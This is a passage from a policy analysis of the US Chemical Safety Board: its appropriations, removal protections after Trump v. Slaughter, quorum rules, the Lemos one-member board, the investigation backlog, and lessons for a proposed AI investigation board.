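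An advance appropriation would have helped the CSB more than two-year money. The CSB committed 99% of its FY 2025 funds within the year, so it would have had almost nothing to carry over. The Congressional Research Service notes that advance appropriations can keep health services running when Congress misses its deadline. The same arrangement could have kept CSB investigators at work during the 43-day shutdown, and the team at Longview would have had money beyond September. Congress could still cancel an advance appropriation, but it would have to pass a law, whereas at present the CSB can run out of money if Congress simply fails to act.

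Industry fees are another possibility. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, which makes it cheap for taxpayers. But Congress still votes on that commission's budget every year, so fees alone wouldn't protect an agency from a president who wants to close it. If an AI investigation body relied on fees, a handful of developers might pay most of its costs, and they would have a reason to lobby for a smaller budget whenever it criticised them.

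### The statute and the removal of members

The Cyber Safety Review Board had much less protection than the CSB because it was created by executive order. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security removed all of the review board's members by ending the appointments of everyone on the department's advisory committees, without needing a vote in Congress. The CSB's survival since 2017 is good evidence that a statute makes an investigative body harder to abolish.

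A statute protects an agency's leaders less than it protects the agency. The CSB's statute allows a member to be removed for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had the same kind of protection until 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court held that FTC commissioners exercise executive power, so the president must be able to remove them at will.

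Whether this applies to the CSB depends on what counts as executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court did not fully define the term but said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. The Court's examples were issuing binding rules on private conduct, ruling on legal claims in-house and suing on behalf of the United States. The CSB does much less of this than the FTC, but its 2020 reporting rule binds private companies, and the board can subpoena evidence from them.

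A ruling on the NTSB suggests that CSB members have little protection from dismissal. In May 2025 the White House removed an NTSB member, Alvin Brown, by e-mail without giving a reason, and he sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump* reports that a federal district judge dismissed his case on 31 October 2026, holding that NTSB members wield executive power and that Congress cannot shield them from removal. One trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and a higher court might yet treat investigators differently from regulators. But Congress modelled the CSB on the NTSB, so a dismissed CSB member would probably lose as well. The AI board that Senator Markey has proposed would also have subpoena power, and its members could expect the same difficulty.

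The *Slaughter* ruling also weakens the administration's constitutional case for closing the CSB. The Court removed FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal at will but left the FTC in place. If the president can also dismiss CSB members at will, the CSB is no longer outside his control.

Congress can still limit a president's influence over such a body. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate confirmation, supermajority votes and a statutory quorum like the NTSB's. A quorum would stop a president from dismissing most of the members and running the agency through one loyal appointee. But a president who wanted no investigations could then block the agency's votes by dismissing members and not nominating replacements.

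## Empty seats, the one-member board and the investigation backlog, 2018 to 2026

A president can also empty the CSB's board without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats vacant as members resign or their terms run out. From May 2020 to February 2022 the five-seat board had one member. It has had two members since July 2025, and the term of at least one ends in February 2027.

### The quorum rule

Under the CSB's November 2025 rule, a quorum is three members, or all the members in office if there are fewer than three.

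| Members in office | Quorum | Votes needed to approve an item |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Three | A majority of those voting, so as few as two |
| Three | Three | Two, but all three must take part |
| Two | Two | Both |
| One | One | That member's, and only on matters that Board Orders allow |
| None | None possible | No approval possible |

A member with a conflict of interest doesn't count towards the quorum. Two remaining members can still decide the matter, but a single remaining member can't. So when the CSB has only two members and one has to step aside from a case, it cannot vote on that case.

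Two members can act, because the quorum rule makes an exception for a board of fewer than three. On 13 February 2026 Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson approved an update to the agency's list of safety priorities (Messer, 2026, *Board Action Report*). Two articles in the trade magazine Safety+Health overlooked this exception. *Chemical Safety Board again without a quorum but pledges more 'terrific work'* (December 2025) reported that two members were too few for a quorum, and *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness* (2026) implied the same.

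### How the board shrank to one

In January 2017 the board had four members, with Vanessa Sutherland as chair. Sutherland resigned in June 2018. The president named no interim chair, so the other three members chose one of their own, Kristen Kulinowski, to run the agency. That summer and autumn, the chairs of the responsible House and Senate committees wrote to the White House asking for nominations. The president nominated Katherine Lemos as chair in July 2019.

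The Senate confirmed Lemos, who had worked at the NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration, in March 2020. By the time she took office on 23 April, the terms of two other members had expired. Kulinowski left on 1 May, three months before her term was due to end, making Lemos the only member of the board.

This took nearly two years from Sutherland's resignation, and Congress could see it coming. But filling a seat is slow even when a president wants it filled. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2020) found that earlier CSB members waited an average of 10.5 months between nomination and confirmation, not counting the time the White House took to find them.

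Lemos obtained a legal opinion that she could act as a "quorum of one", according to Bloomberg Law's *Safety Agency Trump Wants Shut Moves Ahead with 'Quorum of One'* (2020). She told a public meeting that September that there was "no question about the legality" of this, as Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board moving forward with 'quorum of one,' adds staff* reported. The regulation already set the quorum of a depleted board at "the number of members in office", which was one. Lemos's reading seems the better one, though the inspector general thought the wording left the question open.

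The inspector general's practical objections were stronger. Congress wanted five people with technical expertise, and one person was unlikely to have all that expertise or enough time to do five people's work. One person would also hold both the chair's powers and the powers of the members meant to oversee the chair. Federal internal control standards call for dividing such duties among several people to reduce the risk of error, misuse and fraud.

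The second problem arose in April 2021, when Lemos, then the board's only member, revised Board Order 28. Her version removed the members' right to approve budgets, strategic plans and spending above $50,000, and let the chair issue letters of reprimand to other members.

### Lemos's new colleagues and her departure

Owens and Johnson took office on 3 February 2022. According to their account in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Special Review of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Capabilities* (2022), Lemos told them that members' three tasks were voting on reports, voting on recommendations and advocating for the agency, and that staffing and the budget were her responsibility. The Justice Department had tried to settle the same dispute over members' authority in 2000.

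After three months of talks, Owens proposed a new version of Board Order 28 that would restore the members' powers. On 17 May he and Johnson voted for it in writing, using an urgent procedure under which a majority normally settles the matter at once. Lemos calendared it, which suspended the vote. The inspector general found that the content of the new order was lawful, but that the federal regulation overrode the urgent procedure and Lemos was entitled to stop the vote.

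Lemos left on 22 July 2022, before any public vote on the order. That day, her executive counsel signed the paperwork that put the order into effect. In her resignation letter, Lemos blamed the other members' priorities for distracting the agency from its mission.

A year later the inspector general reported that Lemos had improperly spent more than $90,000 on travel, office furnishings and media training for herself (Associated Press, 2023). The largest item was $49,668 for 18 trips between her San Diego home and Washington, her official place of work. The investigators did not substantiate a separate allegation that she had improperly hired two aides.

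Lemos replied that she had relied on her staff's advice. The evidence in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2023) partly supports her, because the staff had assumed that the CSB could pay for the trips until she moved to Washington. But on 8 December 2021 the agency that interprets the federal travel rules told her by e-mail that they did not allow such payments. She then made three more trips at the CSB's expense before she changed her official workplace to San Diego. Sixteen of the 18 trips took place while she was the board's only member. A second member might have questioned them, although the staff's mistake suggests this was far from certain.

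### The backlog

By the summer of 2022 the CSB had 17 unfinished investigations, which the members called "probably the biggest" backlog in its history. The 22 cases that Moure-Eraso inherited in 2010 were more numerous, but the agency was finishing very few. The inspector general's 2022 review gives these figures:

| Fiscal year | Open investigations | Finished | Board members at end of period | Employees / funded positions |
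|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 32 / 48 |
| 2019 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 31 / 47 |
| 2020 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 34 / 40 |
| 2021 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 29 / 38 |
| 2022, to 30 June | 17 | 3 | 3 | 33 / 44 |

A shortage of board members explains little of this. Lemos claimed the power to approve reports by herself and used it. In FY 2021, with one member, the CSB finished as many investigations as in each of the two years when it had three. It published no reports in the first nine months of FY 2022, although the board had three members for almost five of those months.

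A shortage of investigators explains more of the backlog. In August 2022 the CSB had 12, down from more than 20 at times in the previous decade, and five funded investigator posts were vacant. The CSB lost an average of 22% of its workforce a year from FY 2019 to FY 2021, while the EPA lost 7%. A new investigator who takes over a half-written report has to learn the case first. Lemos tried to recruit, and said in September 2020 that the agency had hired seven investigators in a year, but it could not keep enough people.

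Congress had provided money for more staff. Between FY 2019 and FY 2021, the CSB spent an average of 16% less than its budget. Part of the unspent money had been set aside for outside experts, such as metallurgists, whom investigators turned out not to need. But the agency had also advertised only seven vacancies in two years.

More investigators might not have been enough, since the CSB had 22 in FY 2012 and finished two investigations. How managers reviewed reports seems to have mattered at least as much. In the spring of 2021 they introduced a process modelled on the NTSB's, with a more extensive legal review, but never wrote down what that review required. The post of general counsel had been vacant since November 2020. Staff said some reports needed another 18 months of revision to meet requirements that kept changing.

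These complaints come from interviews with 12 employees and a survey of 30, conducted around the time Lemos was leaving. She did not make herself available for an interview, so the review lacks her side. Still, nearly half of those surveyed named senior leadership as the main obstacle to their work, while only three named a lack of staff.

The delays also kept early findings from the public. The CSB used to publish factual updates during an investigation so that companies could act before the final report. The last update, issued in October 2020, covered a November 2019 explosion at a TPC Group plant. The final report on that explosion was still pending in July 2022.

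### Clearing the backlog

In August 2022 Owens and Johnson published a schedule for closing the old cases. They also simplified the review of reports, started hiring investigators and decided to resume factual updates. The agency aimed to cut the average length of an investigation from 22 months to 18.

The CSB's output rose after mid-2022. It issued 57 safety recommendations between October 2017 and June 2022, and 156 between August 2022 and September 2025. The four reports it published in FY 2025 took 12 to 15 months each, so none can have come from the 2022 backlog, which the agency had probably cleared by October 2024. The agency got faster without taking on fewer cases. It opened six investigations in FY 2025, compared with four to seven a year between FY 2018 and FY 2021.

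The board had only two members when this recovery began and three after Catherine Sandoval joined in February 2023, and it never had the full five. Two members who agree with each other and let the staff work can evidently publish reports, but they have less time to visit accident sites and promote recommendations, and the agency depends heavily on both of them staying.

### February 2027

Sandoval resigned in July 2025, more than two years before her term was due to end, leaving Owens and Johnson as the only board members again. Johnson's five-year term began in February 2022 and ends in February 2027. Safety+Health gives that end date for Owens too, but this is probably wrong.

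Owens joined the board on the same day as Johnson, but his term appears to end later. In July 2022 Biden nominated him as chair "for a term of five years" (Biden 2022, *Nominations Sent to the Senate*), and the Senate confirmed him that December. CSB's *Chairperson Steve Owens* dates this term from 15 January 2023, which would take it to January 2028. The EPA Office of Inspector General also wrote in May 2026 that Johnson's term would end first.

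The statute leaves some doubt about when Owens's term ends. CSB's *Legislative Authority* sets five-year terms for "members of the Board", including the chair, but gives no separate term for the chair. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate considered separate nominations for Sutherland as member and as chair when she joined in 2015. Owens's second nomination was only for the chair. Someone could therefore argue that his seat as a member still expires in February 2027 and that he cannot remain chair without it. The official documents support the later date, and Owens will most likely be the only member from February 2027.

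At the usual pace, a nomination now would come too late to prevent this. If the president nominated someone in December 2026 and the Senate took the average 10.5 months, the new member would arrive in the autumn of 2027.

### The rules for a board of one or none

The CSB has changed its rules several times on what a lone member may do. In 2022, partly in reaction to Lemos, Owens and Johnson adopted a version of Board Order 28 that barred a lone member from almost everything that needed a vote. The inspector general warned that year that this could make the agency unworkable. A CSB rule, *Organization and Functions of the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board* (2023), put the general limit into federal regulation but left the exceptions to Board Orders.

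| Board Order 28, version | Lone member may approve reports | Lone member may approve spending above $50,000 | Lone member may change Board Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Not addressed, but Lemos did | Yes, as chair | Not addressed, but Lemos did |
| May 2022 | No | No | No |
| July 2025 | No | Only to keep the agency running | No |
| June 2026 | Yes | Up to $350,000 per item | No |

In May 2026, the inspector general reported that a lone member could not approve reports or recommendations, among other things. CSB's *Board Order 028* of 23 June 2026 made that out of date by allowing a lone member to approve both. The member may also submit the budget and renew existing contracts of any size.

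But the lone member may not lay off staff, reorganise the agency or appoint permanent heads of its main offices. The November 2025 regulation separately forbids a lone member to change any regulation or Board Order, so a lone member can no longer do what Lemos did in 2021. These limits would also hinder a lone member who wanted to help a president close the agency from inside. Two members could vote together to lift them.

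Under the new order, either Owens or Johnson can block a report by voting against it while both are in office, but once one of them leaves, the other can approve reports alone. The CSB has given up some of the protection of a second opinion so that it can keep publishing, which is probably the right choice because reports are its main product. However, the order doesn't resolve the inspector general's objection that one person would be doing work meant for five.

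A companion order of 24 June 2026 automatically gives the last remaining member the chair's executive powers, which would otherwise require a vote of the members to transfer. If no members remain, an employee whom the chair has chosen in advance takes over most of a lone member's powers. If the chair has chosen nobody, the job goes first to the head of investigations and recommendations, then to other senior staff in a fixed order. That employee could keep investigations going and pay the bills, but could not hold public meetings or approve reports or recommendations, so finished drafts would have to wait until the Senate confirmed a new member.

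### Terms that end and terms that continue

NTSB members also serve five-year terms, but under *49 USC 1111* a member whose term has ended "may continue to serve until a successor is appointed and qualified". The corresponding passage of the CSB's statute has no such clause, and CSB members leave when their terms end.

Under the NTSB's rule, the two CSB members whose terms expired before Lemos arrived could have stayed, and she might never have been the only member. Johnson could also stay past February 2027. The rule would not have kept Sutherland, Kulinowski or Sandoval, who all chose to leave early. It also gives a president who likes the existing members less reason to nominate new ones, so the Senate may go years without a say in who serves.

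The NTSB's statute also gives the chair a separate fixed term, which avoids the kind of uncertainty there was over Owens, and provides for a vice chair who takes over when the chair's post is vacant. The CSB has had to work out both matters for itself.

The CSB's quorum rule is more forgiving than the NTSB's. The NTSB needs three members however many are in office, so it would have to stop voting if it fell to two. Another five-seat federal safety body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, has lost its quorum this way. It had already done so when its acting chair's term ended in October 2025 and left it with one member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). A fixed quorum prevents one person from using the full board's powers, but it is much less likely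 to stop a board from voting when members can stay until their successors arrive.
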